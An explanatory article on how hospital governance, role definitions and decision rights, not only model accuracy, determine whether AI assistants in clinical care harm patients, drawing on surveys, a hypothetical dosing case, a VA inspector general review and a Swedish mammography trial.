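# Governance and role-authority failures in deploying AI assistants in clinical settings

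## AI assistants in hospitals and the failures that are not the model's

An AI assistant in a hospital is software that drafts, summarises, advises or acts in patient care when staff or patients ask it to. Most assistants now run on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Doctors use assistants to write up visits, nurses use them to catch up on a patient's history, and patients use them to ask about an appointment or a bill.

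Governance and role-authority failures can injure a patient even when an AI assistant works exactly as its makers intended. The hospital chooses the tool, decides what work it is for, and decides who will check its output and who can switch it off. These failures occur when it makes those decisions badly or forgets to assign the people responsible for checking the assistant and switching it off. When an assistant contributes to patient harm, people suspect the model first, often rightly, but the hospital's decisions can also be a cause.

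### What the assistants do

In the fullest recent count, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals to a survey that ran from April to October 2025. About 81% of hospitals used some kind of AI. This includes predictive models, such as software that scores inpatients for their risk of sepsis, which many hospitals used long before language models arrived. The share using generative AI, which writes new text, is a closer measure of assistant use. It was 77%, up from 32% a year earlier.

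Many doctors at a hospital that owns an AI tool may never use it. For its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), the American Medical Association asked 1,692 physicians, in all kinds of practice, about their own use of AI, and 72% reported at least one use in their work. The headline figure of 81% also counts physicians who were only aware of such tools in their practice. The two surveys worded their categories differently, so the paired figures below are only roughly comparable.

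| Task | Hospitals using AI for it, 2025 | Physicians using AI for it, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing visit notes and similar records | 73% | 28% |
| Supporting clinical decisions or diagnosis | 54% | 17% |
| Drafting messages to patients | 42% | 19% |
| Writing discharge documents | 34% | 30% |
| Summarising the patient's chart | 33% (for nursing handover) | 28% |

The 73% in the first row refers to ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the medical note. Physicians most often used AI to summarise medical research and standards of care (39%), but this use has no row because the hospital survey did not ask about it. A doctor can do this on a phone with a tool the hospital never bought, and many do. Rai's *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance* reports a survey by the publisher Elsevier of 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries.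 Among those who used AI for work, 56% frequently or always used general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT. TechTarget's *AI adoption in healthcare moves faster than readiness* describes a much smaller survey by the equipment maker Philips, in which 72% of 202 American health workers used personal AI tools when their employer's fell short.

*Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a November survey by Doximity in which more than half of physicians used AI every day. Written policies are less common. Ipsos surveyed 355 physicians and nurses in March 2026 for the publisher Wolters Kluwer Health, and only 27% said their organisation had published a policy on generative AI, according to TechTarget's *Survey*. Of those who knew of a policy, 22% knew of one that set out which responsibilities belong to clinicians and which to the tools. Vendors paid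 for several of these surveys and the samples are small, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Some clinicians who have never heard of a policy may work in a hospital that has one, but a policy they don't know about gives them little more guidance than no policy.

Assistants are also beginning to prepare orders as well as notes. In February 2026 Epic, the leading American supplier of electronic health records, released AI Charting, which drafts the note from the conversation and queues orders for tests or drugs. TechTarget's *Epic's AI Charting goes live* reports that seven organisations were using it at launch. TechTarget's *Oracle Health expands Clinical AI Agent to nurses* reports that Oracle, an Epic competitor, has extended its assistant to hospital nurses, who can chart by voice and read an AI summary before they meet the patient.

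### Who may decide what on a ward

Hospitals had settled most questions of authority long before AI assistants existed. A regulator licenses each doctor, nurse and pharmacist, and the licence comes with a scope of practice, which defines the acts that members of that profession may perform. A hospital then narrows that scope, for example by allowing only certain surgeons to do certain operations.

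Most of what happens to a patient starts with an order, an instruction signed by a licensed prescriber that authorizes other people to act. For a drug, the doctor signs the order, a pharmacist checks it before the pharmacy releases the medicine, and a nurse checks the patient, drug and dose again at the bedside. Protocols, the written procedures for common situations, set these steps in advance. Some also let nurses act without a new order when a patient meets stated conditions. A nurse who doubts the dose calls the prescriber, and if they cannot agree, the question goes to a senior doctor. This process, called escalation, works because everyone on the ward knows whom to ask next.

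An assistant has no licence and no place in that chain. Its output is a draft until someone with the right to adopt it does so. An order in Epic's queue, for example, takes effect only when a clinician signs it. The same holds for advice. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient with chest pain in the emergency department, where the physician reads the software's risk estimate alongside the heart tracing and blood results before acting on it.

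One government's attempt to do without that signature shows how much depends on it. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a pilot, outside hospitals, in which an AI agent renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. To allow this, the state had to promise not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against the developer, Doctronic, as long as the company keeps to a contract. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors were still reviewing the agent's work in the first phase.

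Signing an AI assistant's draft is a different job from making the decision. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, compares the change with what happened to pilots in the 1970s and 1980s, when autopilots shifted their job from flying the aircraft to monitoring it. Pilots began to miss warnings, trust the equipment too much and lose their manual skills, and it took research, redesign and training to bring those errors under control. A hospital that installs an assistant gives its staff a similar supervising role, whether or not anyone has written down what it involves.

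### One wrong dose, four causes

A hypothetical case helps separate the possible causes. A 74-year-old woman who weighs 80 kg and has severe kidney disease comes in with a blood clot in her leg. The usual dose of enoxaparin, an injected blood thinner, is 1 mg per kilogram of body weight every twelve hours. Because the kidneys clear the drug, patients with severe kidney disease get that dose only once a day, so she should receive 80 mg once a day. The assistant suggests 80 mg twice a day, a doctor signs the order, and two days later she bleeds into her abdomen.

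Suppose first that the hospital had tested the assistant and approved it to suggest doses of blood thinners. The kidney result was in the chart. The doctor and the pharmacist both made the required checks and missed the mistake. This is a **capability failure** because the model's output was wrong for the task it was approved to do.

Now suppose that the hospital had bought the assistant to draft notes and had never tested it on doses. The doctor asked it for a dose anyway, because the text box allowed the question and the assistant answered confidently. This is a **role failure**, the use of an assistant for a function other than the one the hospital defined, tested and approved. The term also covers the people who supervise the assistant. If a hospital trains a nurse to check drafted notes for completeness, then relies on the same nurse to confirm that the doses in them are correct, it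 has put the nurse in the wrong role, however well the software performs.

In another version, the hospital approved the assistant for dosing on the condition that somebody would compare each suggestion with the kidney results, but nobody was assigned to do it. The doctor assumed the pharmacy was checking, and the pharmacist assumed the doctor already had. A **governance failure** is an event caused or allowed by missing or defective rules, ownership, oversight or monitoring. Here the hospital lacked ownership, which is easily lost. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) examined how hospitals oversee their predictive models. According to Healthcare Dive, nearly three-quarters of hospitals had more than one body accountable for evaluating the models in 2024, and a quarter had four or more. Having several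 accountable bodies may well be better than having one, unless each relies on the others to do the evaluation.

The same version becomes an **authority failure** if the pharmacist noticed the dose but let it pass, not knowing whether the pharmacy could hold an order that had come through the assistant. In an authority failure, a person or system makes a decision it was not entitled to make, or a decision is not made because nobody knew who was entitled to make it. Software that sent the order to the pharmacy without any signature would be making a decision it was not entitled to make.

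Finally, suppose that every rule was in place. The procedure required a pharmacist to check the dose before the first injection. The pharmacy was slow that afternoon, so the nurse took the drug from the ward cabinet and skipped the check. Any action that differs from the written procedure is a **departure from protocol**, and this one was unjustified because the patient was stable and could have waited an hour. If she had been collapsing with a clot in her lungs, giving the first dose without the check might have been justified. The difference between justified and unjustified departures is not simple, and hospitals often misjudge it.

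The assistant suggests the same wrong dose in all four versions, but under these definitions it counts as a capability failure only in those where the hospital had approved the assistant for dosing. Approval sets the standard that the output has to meet, and a tool that nobody tested for dosing has no such standard. The rule is meant to be practical, though some readers will find it too lenient. In the note-drafting version, the hospital would learn little from measuring the assistant's dosing accuracy and needs to find out why its doctors were asking it about doses.

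An event can also fit more than one label. In the version with no assigned checker, the model still got an approved task wrong, so the event is both a capability failure and a governance failure. This overlap causes most of the difficulty in real cases.

### Harm, near misses and layers of defence

The bleeding in this case is an adverse event, which is unintended harm to a patient that medical care caused or contributed to. If the bedside nurse had spotted the dose and stopped it, this would have been a near miss, an error that could have harmed a patient but did not. Some reporting systems use a separate term for an error that reached the patient but did no harm. Safety staff value near-miss reports because they provide almost the same information as reports of adverse events, without a patient being harmed.

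After a serious event, a hospital normally carries out a root cause analysis, in which a team reconstructs what happened step by step and looks for the conditions that made each step possible. The team might start from the finding that a nurse skipped a check, then ask why the pharmacy was slow and why the medication cabinet opened without a pharmacist's approval. If an AI assistant was involved, the team must also establish what the software produced and what the hospital had approved it for, which requires separate methods.

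This way of working draws on the British psychologist James Reason, who studied industrial and transport accidents as well as medical ones. He described an organisation's defences as a row of slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice stops most errors but has holes that open, close and move, and an accident happens when holes in every slice briefly line up. Some holes are active failures, the slips and violations of people in direct contact with the patient. Others are latent conditions, which managers and designers create and which can go unnoticed for years. In the nurse's case, the skipped check was an active failure, and the lack of anyone responsible for the check had been a latent condition since the assistant went live.

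Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an AI assistant gets one dose in 50 wrong, and that the doctor, the pharmacist and the nurse each miss one wrong dose in ten. If they miss errors independently of each other, all three will miss one wrong dose in a thousand, so one suggestion in 50,000 will lead to a wrong injection. Without the pharmacist's check, the rate rises to one in 5,000. To make up for that lost check, the model would have to make a tenth as many errors.

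The assumption most likely to fail in this calculation is that the checks are independent. Suppose all three people read the patient's kidney function from the same AI summary, and the summary is wrong. The error that misleads the doctor will probably mislead the other two as well. In the worst case, three checks catch no more errors than one, and the rate rises to one in 500. A count of completed checks would not reveal the problem, because all three would be recorded as done.

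### The claim and the obvious objection

Many people who write about safety in this field hold that a large share of AI-related errors come from how hospitals deploy the software, and that the model itself is often not to blame. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes that hospitals review AI failures in regular case meetings, as surgeons have long reviewed deaths and complications. It makes the more cautious claim that an AI-related event may come from the interaction of the model's behaviour with the user's interpretation, the interface, the workflow and the institution's controls. This claim does not establish how common such events are.

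The dosing case raises an obvious objection to the claim. In all four versions, the assistant suggested the wrong dose. A better model would have suggested the right one, and the woman would not have bled, whatever the hospital had failed to approve, assign or enforce. On this view, all four versions are model errors, and the hospital should buy a better model.

The quality of the model also affects how well staff work with it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI and found that accurate, reliable tools that complemented human strengths consistently improved team performance, while tools that raised frequent false alarms added to the burden of review. Some of what looks like a failing workflow may therefore be staff coping with a poor product. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general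 practitioners from August 2025, 45 of the 141 who used ambient scribes reported seeing errors often or always, and 20 of the 141 described errors with significant to critical implications. These are self-reports from outside hospitals and concern an earlier generation of tools, but they make it hard to treat the model as a minor source of failure.

Still, the fact that a better model would have prevented the harm does not show that the model alone was at fault. A pharmacist who caught the dose would also have saved the patient in every version. And a better model would leave gaps in three of the four hospitals: doctors ask a note-taking tool about dosing in one, nobody is responsible for a check in another, and a nurse bypasses the pharmacy in the third. Those gaps could let the next error reach a patient, even if it did not come from an AI.

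In another version of the case, a more accurate assistant would not have helped. The woman is already on two injections a day when a new blood test shows that her kidneys are failing. The assistant correctly recommends a single daily dose, but its message goes to a doctor whose shift has ended. The night doctor sees it but believes that only the day team may change the treatment, and so does the nurse. The woman gets the next injection and bleeds, because nobody knows who is entitled to act on the recommendation.

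The objection refutes the crudest form of the claim, in which each event has a single cause, either the model or the hospital. It does not refute the claim that in a substantial share of events, the output was right for its task or was wrong in a way that a working governance arrangement would have caught. Research has done little to test this. Strong and colleagues found that studies often discussed accountability and patient safety but rarely evaluated them, and that most measured how well people did a task in the short term, while few tracked patient outcomes. To estimate how often this happens, hospitals would have to record separately, for each event, whether the output was wrong for the approved task and whether the people and rules around it worked as they should.

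## Defining what the assistant may be used for

A hospital needs a role definition for its AI assistant, a short document that sets out what the assistant may do, for whom, with what information and to what effect. Without a written description of the approved task, the hospital can't judge whether an output was wrong for that task. A product name on a purchase form isn't enough, because the same language model can draft a letter, summarise a chart and suggest a dose, and the hospital may have tested it on only one of these.

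Manufacturers of medical devices already write a similar definition. In Britain they must state an intended purpose covering the device's function, its users, the clinical context and how its outputs should influence decisions, according to *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, a report from the MHRA, the country's regulator of medicines and devices. A hospital's definition will usually be narrower than the vendor's, because the hospital should approve only the uses it has checked on its own wards.

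For the woman with the blood clot, the hospital could have written two definitions for one piece of software. The entries below are invented.

| Element | Drafting notes | Suggesting enoxaparin doses |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Draft the note of a ward round from a recording | Suggest a dose and interval for a new clot |
| Users | Trained doctors on the medical wards | Doctors who may prescribe blood thinners |
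| Patients | Adults who have agreed to the recording | Adults who are not pregnant or on dialysis |
| Inputs | The recording and the current drug list | Today's weight and a kidney result less than 24 hours old |
| What the output may influence | The record, after the doctor signs | The order, after the doctor signs and a pharmacist compares it with the kidney result |
| Autonomy | Drafts only | Suggests only, and cannot queue an order |
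| Excluded uses | Diagnoses, doses or advice that nobody voiced on the round | Other blood thinners, and changes to a dose already running |

The entry on how the assistant influences treatment is the hardest to get right, because a note's influence is less obvious than a dose recommendation's. A doctor on a later shift may prescribe from a note the assistant wrote. If the assistant left out an allergy, the note has influenced treatment even though nobody asked the assistant for advice.

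A written exclusion is easy to add, but users can easily ignore it. It would not have stopped the doctor who asked a note-drafting tool for a dose, though it would have helped investigators classify the event afterwards. In *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), the regulator MHRA ranks warnings as the weakest way to reduce a risk and expects manufacturers to design out foreseeable misuse first. A hospital can ask its vendor to do the same.

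### How much the assistant may do by itself

*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen et al., 2025) sorts medical language models by the actions they may take. At the lowest level, a model only explains, so it can tell a patient what an MRI scan is but not whether she needs one. At the second level, it transforms information, for example by extracting the drug list from a discharge note. At the third level, decision support, it makes recommendations for a particular patient. At the highest level, it acts as a supervised agent that gathers earlier results, drafts an order and queues it for a clinician's signature.

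A hospital should ask for more evidence at each higher level of use. For explanations, it can test accuracy, completeness and readability. For extraction, it also needs to know whether the tool captured every important item and whether staff can trace each one to its source. A tool that recommends treatment should give the same answer when someone rewords the case, state a level of confidence that matches how often it is right, and rarely suggest a drug that the patient can't take. With an agent, the hospital must check that each order matches what the clinician intended and that a log shows who approved it. Exam-style benchmarks, on which models now score very well, are mostly relevant to the two lowest levels.

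However, a level number is a poor entry for the autonomy row, because the same number means different things on different scales. On the scale that Ye and colleagues use, level 3 is the supervised agent that queues orders. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills for Healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-step scale on which level 3 covers software that finishes a bounded digital task, such as a summary. Descriptive labels are also unclear. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20 American developers, clinicians and researchers interviewed had no shared meaning for "agentic", and that systems sold as autonomous were working under near-total human oversight. A hospital can avoid this ambiguity by listing the permitted actions, for example that the assistant may read the chart and draft an order but may not send it.

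### The same software in different roles

The MHRA guidance discusses nine products built on the recording and transcription technology that ambient scribes use. A scribe that summarises the consultation for a clinician to check is not a medical device. It becomes one if the maker adds a "generated insights" option that offers diagnoses or treatments, even with an on-screen warning that the feature doesn't replace ordinary diagnosis. A scribe that saves its notes without review and orders follow-up tests by itself is also a medical device, though all three scribes could run on the same language model.

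An assistant's legal status depends on how its maker advertises it as well as on its role. Another scribe in the guidance does exactly what the summarising one does, but it counts as a device only because its maker advertises it as guiding diagnosis and treatment planning. That is sensible for a regulator, since buyers act on such claims, but the two scribes will make the same mistakes, so a hospital should check them in the same way.

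An assistant's status as a medical device can change even if its work does not. The second version of NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* advised that a scribe using generative AI to summarise would likely qualify as a device. In July 2026 the MHRA took the opposite view, and the Royal College of Physicians expressed concern. A hospital that tested its scribes only because they were devices would then have had no reason to continue testing them.

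The safeguards a hospital needs depend on what the assistant will be used for. For note drafting, the hospital would compare drafts with recordings, check them closely for omissions, and have a clinician who was in the room read each draft. For dosing, it would need test cases that include patients with failing kidneys and very high or low weights, a pharmacist's check, and a rule for what happens when the kidney function result is missing. A hospital that uses one product for both jobs needs both sets of safeguards.

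### The chat tools at Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) got this wrong on a large scale. Its health service gave staff two general-purpose chat tools for use with patient information: VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. It was also piloting an ambient scribe, Ambient AI Scribe. In October 2025 the department's independent inspector general began reviewing the clinical use of generative AI, and found a risk serious enough to publish before finishing the review.

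The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a short memorandum dated 15 January, was an early warning. The inspectors had learned that the department's chief AI officer and the acting director of the National AI Institute, which had three staff, were driving AI in the health service through an informal collaboration. Their teams had introduced the chat tools for clinical use without coordinating with the National Center for Patient Safety, which helps oversee the health service's safety programmes. The service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI.

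The full report, VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed on 11 June. The inspectors couldn't determine how much staff used the chat tools for clinical work because the department had no way to measure it. Instead, they examined an application where staff shared prompts, the written instructions they gave the tools. Of 135 prompts, 79 were clinical, of which 56 were for writing clinical notes, 17 for summaries and 6 for other purposes. Staff chose what to upload, so these figures are a poor measure of how often they used the tools for patient care. The figures are better evidence of what clinicians wanted the tools for, which was mostly work like the scribe's.

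The department nevertheless put the scribe and the chat tools under very different rules. The White House budget office, which sets AI policy for federal agencies, calls an AI use high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on health and safety, among other things. Its examples include diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment. The department classed the scribe as high-impact, so it had to test the scribe before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its users, add human oversight, offer remedies or appeals, and collect feedback from users and the public.

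The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) did not class VA GPT or Copilot Chat as high-impact, so the requirements for high-impact AI did not apply to them. A doctor could get a visit note from the AI scribe, which had these safeguards, or get much the same note without them by pasting a transcript into a chat window with a colleague's untested prompt.

The department was generally willing to label AI uses high-impact. Nextgov's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* reports that the department's 2025 inventory listed 367 AI uses and rated 215 of them high-impact. A likelier explanation for the chatbots' missing designation is that they can do almost anything and so seem to have no particular use to classify, whereas a scribe has a specific use.

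VA leaders told the inspectors that the chat tools were like search engines, and stressed the individual user's responsibility. The inspectors called the analogy flawed. A search engine finds links to existing pages, but a chat tool combines and transforms its sources into new text, such as a record entry made from the transcript of a visit. Doctors can see who wrote a page they reach through a link, but to find what is missing from a generated note, they must compare it with the visit.

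The inspectors cited Asgari and colleagues (2025), who tested AI-written clinical documentation and found a hallucination rate of 1.5% and an omission rate of 3.5%. The researchers judged 44% of the hallucinations and 17% of the omissions to be major, meaning they could have affected diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. Newer models probably do better, but the inspectors' complaint still holds because error rates depend partly on the prompt and the department was not testing the prompts.

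The leaders also wanted staff to get the tools quickly and considered some safeguards impractical. One said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". A budget office memorandum had told agencies to remove bureaucratic requirements that hold back innovation, but it also required them to manage risk in proportion to the expected risk. The inspectors thought the leaders had not acknowledged how consequential the clinical use was.

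This argument is stronger than the analogy. Two small teams could hardly have put every prompt through all the scribe's requirements, and clinicians who have no official tool may turn to a private one. But testing every prompt was unnecessary, because the 56 note-writing prompts serve roughly the same role. A few tested prompts for that role would have covered most of the clinical prompts in the sample.

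Clinicians can't manage a risk locally if their organisation gives them mixed signals about it. One VA AI leader said the chat tools were "not purpose-built as clinical solutions", while the department was offering training and tip sheets on using them clinically. It would be harsh to blame doctors for a role failure that was primarily a governance failure, since the department encouraged them to use the tools without ever defining the tools' role.

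The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat, one of the two products they had criticised the department for leaving unclassified, but they gave it a different role. They had it review interview transcripts and other evidence using standard, peer-reviewed prompts, then checked the output against the originals. They did not consider this use high-impact because the output was not the principal basis for any decision.

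The VA Office of Inspector General made three recommendations to the under secretary who heads the health service:

- define the permissible clinical uses of the chat tools, who oversees them and how to reduce the risks;
- evaluate whether to adapt the safeguards for the scribe to the chat tools;
- bring AI risks into the existing patient safety programmes and train staff to report AI-related events, since a search of the incident database had found no mention of AI.

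The under secretary agreed "in principle" to define the uses and fully to the other two recommendations. The under secretary promised guidance for specified applications, including performance tests before deployment, continued monitoring, training for each use and penalties for inappropriate use. The target date for all three is April 2027, fifteen months after the first warning. An earlier fix, made after the January memorandum, gave the patient safety centre a seat on the subcommittee that assesses AI.

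After that memorandum, a VA official told Nextgov that clinicians use AI only as a support tool and that staff always make care decisions. That may well be true of all 79 clinical prompts, but the department had classed the scribe as high-impact even though clinicians review its drafts too.

### Clinical impact without autonomy

An agent skill is a more elaborate version of the prompts that VA staff swapped. It is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference files, that an AI agent loads when a task matches the skill's description. A skill lets one clinic reuse another's procedure, but it also lets people use that procedure in settings its author didn't anticipate.

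Xu and colleagues took a list of 58,159 public skills from the platform ClawHub on 20 April 2026 and used a language model to pick out 557 that concerned healthcare. A second model rated each skill's autonomy and its effect on clinical decisions. The table shows how many skills received each combination of ratings, with autonomy rising from left to right.

| Effect on clinical decisions | Passive tool | Active assistant | Delegated executor | Supervised actor | Autonomous agent |
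|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives them | 0 | 23 | 20 | 12 | 1 |
| Influences them | 2 | 80 | 110 | 59 | 0 |
| Informs them | 15 | 17 | 27 | 7 | 0 |
| None | 21 | 47 | 87 | 29 | 0 |

The largest numbers do not run from the bottom left to the top right, as they would if autonomy were a good stand-in for clinical impact. Of the 205 skills at the two lowest levels of autonomy, 105 influence or drive decisions, while 29 of the 107 supervised actors have no clinical impact. The one autonomous agent is an emergency tool that can call for help and broadcast the user's location when the user can't respond.

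Ordinary technical risk ratings have the same weakness. They are based on which data a skill can reach and what it can change, so a skill that only writes text may be rated safe even if it could persuade someone to stop taking a drug. A hospital that screens assistants only by what they can access will miss this risk, so it also has to consider what people will do after reading the output.

Only 163 of the 557 skills (29%) carried a disclaimer or a statement of scope. Even that share overstates the safeguards, because many disclaimers simply leave the checking to the user. Xu and colleagues propose attaching the review status, version history and limits on intended use to the skill itself, so that this information stays with it.

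Few of these skills are likely to be in use on a ward. Patients and consumers were the largest group of intended users, at 37%, compared with 20% for clinicians, and the most popular skill had only 230 installs. The ratings are also based on the developers' descriptions, not on observed use. The study provides little direct evidence about hospitals, but it gives a fair idea of how rarely people who write clinical procedures for AI agents state where those procedures stop applying.

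### Use without approval

A role definition has no effect on a tool that the hospital doesn't know about. In a June 2025 letter, NHS England told hospital trusts and general practitioners to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with suppliers of scribes that did not meet its standards, as HSJ's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* (2025) reported. NHS England also warned that liability would fall on the local trust, practice or clinician. Healthcare Management's *Doctors ‘using unapproved AI software’ to record appointments, investigation reveals* quotes a passage of the letter describing some of the products as "still being widely used in clinical practice".

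Suppliers had been approaching NHS organisations directly, and compliance was a lot of work for the buyer. SSLMCs, a body that represents general practitioners, told practices that each deployment needed a clinical safety case, a data protection assessment and a trained clinical safety officer, but that it was unrealistic for every practice to appoint its own officer. A hospital trust has more staff for this work, but the temptation to start using the scribe before finishing it is the same, because the scribe saves time from the first day.

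In January 2026, seven months after the letter, NHS England published a list of 19 registered suppliers (The Pharmaceutical Journal, *NHS urges sector to take advantage of AI scribes*). The suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that their submissions are complete. A place on the list therefore doesn't show that a scribe works on a noisy ward, and it doesn't replace the hospital's own approval.

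Unapproved use can involve an unapproved tool or an approved one. A doctor may record a visit with a phone app that the trust has never seen, or ask the trust's approved AI scribe to suggest a diagnosis. The app may leave no trace in the trust's systems, so managers may hear of it only after something goes wrong. If the trust keeps the scribe's logs, an audit can find the request for a diagnosis. The Philips survey of American health workers suggests that banning either use is unlikely to work for long if clinicians have no approved tool that does the job.

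Pilots can also become a way around approval, because a pilot with no end date is hard to tell from an unapproved deployment. NHS England limits pilots to four months and does not exempt them from its standards.

### Drift from an approved use to a riskier one

An approved use can also become riskier without anyone deciding that it should, for example when a vendor adds features. One test case at the MHRA workshop in February 2026 was TORTUS, a scribe that its maker had registered in the lowest-risk class of device. The difficulty was defining when it would stop supporting documentation and start supporting clinical decisions. Another case was a health coach that the company Numan sold as a wellness tool but planned to use to explain users' blood results. Participants thought it would approach the boundary once it began to interpret a person's own medical data.

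Users can also take an assistant beyond its intended purpose. NHS England warns that this may happen unintentionally when a scribe accepts free-text instructions. A doctor who asks the scribe to tidy up a note may next ask what the consultation missed, which is a request for clinical advice.

Suppose a hospital approves an AI scribe in March to write notes. In May an update adds a list of the follow-up tasks the doctor mentioned. By July the scribe is suggesting tests that nobody mentioned, and in September it queues them as orders. Each step is small and convenient, and a clinician still signs everything. But by September the hospital is using a supervised agent and has evidence only for a note-taker. Epic's AI Charting already works like the September version.

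The workshop participants doubted that disclaimers would prevent this and wanted technical guardrails. They also thought that a regulated tool that refuses too many requests may drive users to a general chatbot that refuses fewer. Hospitals should still use guardrails, but a hospital that tightens them should monitor where users take refused questions.

The MHRA expects manufacturers to reassess whether the device rules apply each time they change a product. A hospital has the same reason to review its definition of the assistant's role after an update. It can list the functions the update added, read a sample of recent requests, and decide whether each function and request falls within the approved role.

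### A role fixed in advance and tested

A Swedish trial of AI in breast screening tested a much more tightly defined role. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. The trial used AI to decide which mammograms needed only one reader and to mark suspicious areas for the radiologists. This is an easier case than most, because the software analyses images and does not produce free text, and because screening is far more uniform than ward work.

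Lång, Josefsson and colleagues set out the software's role in detail in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. Transpara version 1.7.0 gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. They viewed the images first without the software's marks, then with them. When the software failed to produce a score, which happened for 306 of 39,996 women, the examination went to standard double reading. A radiologist always decided whether to recall a woman for further tests.

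The researchers also set a safety limit in advance. They could halt the trial after 80,000 women had joined if AI-supported reading was finding only 3 cancers per 1,000 women. It found 6.1 per 1,000, compared with 5.1 for standard double reading, and the radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

The radiologists were supposed to recall the women with the highest 1% of scores, except for obvious false positives, which left room for judgement. They recalled 189 of the 490 women in this group, and 136 of those recalled had cancer. The radiologists were clearly not just following the score. Either most of the other flags were obvious false positives, or they took the instruction loosely.

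*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result for 105,934 randomly assigned women. The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are not detected at screening but are diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The researchers set a limit beforehand of at most 20% more interval cancers with AI-supported reading. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end is just below the limit of 1.20, so AI-supported reading met the researchers' criterion. The confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

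Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

The trial showed that this software, in this role, did at least as well as two readers at one centre where most of the radiologists were experienced. A hospital could not rely on that evidence to justify using the same software to clear low-scoring women without a radiologist. The trial also did not compare a fixed role with a loosely defined one, so it can't show that defining the role carefully produced these results.

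The version number is part of the assistant's role. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that version 2.1 of one mammography model gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. The newer version looks better, but under rules like the Swedish ones, switching to it would also change which women get a second reader.

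Where the assistant is used also matters. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's mammography AI at 12 NHS sites, without affecting patients' care. The cases there differed enough from the earlier data that the researchers found they needed to reset the software's threshold.

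## Deciding who may approve, act, override and stop

Staff may know exactly what an assistant is for and still not know who may approve it, change it, act on its output, overrule it, investigate it or switch it off. For example, a definition of the mammography software's role does not establish who may set a new threshold for it.

The authority to approve, act, override or stop is a decision right, meaning an entitlement to make a particular decision that colleagues will then treat as settled. The holder also needs the power to enforce the decision and the information to make it well. The entries below are illustrations, though several have real counterparts.

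| Decision | Nobody holds it | Two people hold it | The holder lacks power or information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the tool | Staff use it anyway, or nobody dares to | A department head accepts a tool that the committee refused | A risk officer refuses a tool without being able to judge it |
| Change its version or settings | Vendor updates go live unexamined | IT and the pharmacy each adjust an alert threshold | The technician who sees the fault may not alter the software |
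| Act on its output | A correct warning goes unused | Two doctors each change the dose | The doctor who must sign can't see the kidney result |
| Override it | Staff follow advice they doubt | One doctor rejects a finding and another accepts it | A nurse objects, but the order has already gone through |
| Investigate it | Reports pile up unanswered | The hospital and the vendor each wait for the other's findings | The investigator can't get the logs |
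| Switch it off | A faulty tool keeps running | One manager stops it and another restarts it | The owner has to ask the vendor to do it |

### Approving and changing the tool

*Barriers and How to Address Them* describes unclear authority to approve AI tools at academic medical centres. A resident (a doctor in training) can track patients in a spreadsheet without asking anyone. But if the resident wants a language model to summarise a patient's history, there may be no policy that allows or forbids it and no committee with the authority to decide. Some requests stall with a risk officer who can refuse a tool but lacks the technical background to evaluate it. Elsewhere, clinicians stop asking and use the model without approval.

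Giving the decision to a committee helps only if the committee can refuse. CommonSpirit Health, an American system of 150 hospitals, has a 25-member committee that has turned down 17 proposed uses, according to *Avoiding Missteps*, the American Hospital Association's account of its leadership summit. During a contract renegotiation, the committee dropped an ambient scribe vendor that couldn't meet the system's terms on patient data. A single department whose doctors liked the scribe would probably have found it harder to drop the vendor.

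Approval covers one version with particular settings, so the hospital must also decide who may change either. In *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity*, Tian, Zhao and colleagues followed an AI platform for 18 months at the First Hospital of Hebei Medical University in China. The platform interviewed outpatients before their appointments, suggested treatments to cancer teams and predicted blood levels of the antidepressant duloxetine. The hospital temporarily suspended one of the three services because staff were unsure who had authority over model updates. Tian and colleagues add that technical staff may hear about problems they have no power to fix.

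The suspension was probably the right decision. Going without a tool for a few weeks or months is a minor setback if it reveals that nobody had the authority to make a particular decision, and somebody at the hospital evidently did have the authority to stop the service.

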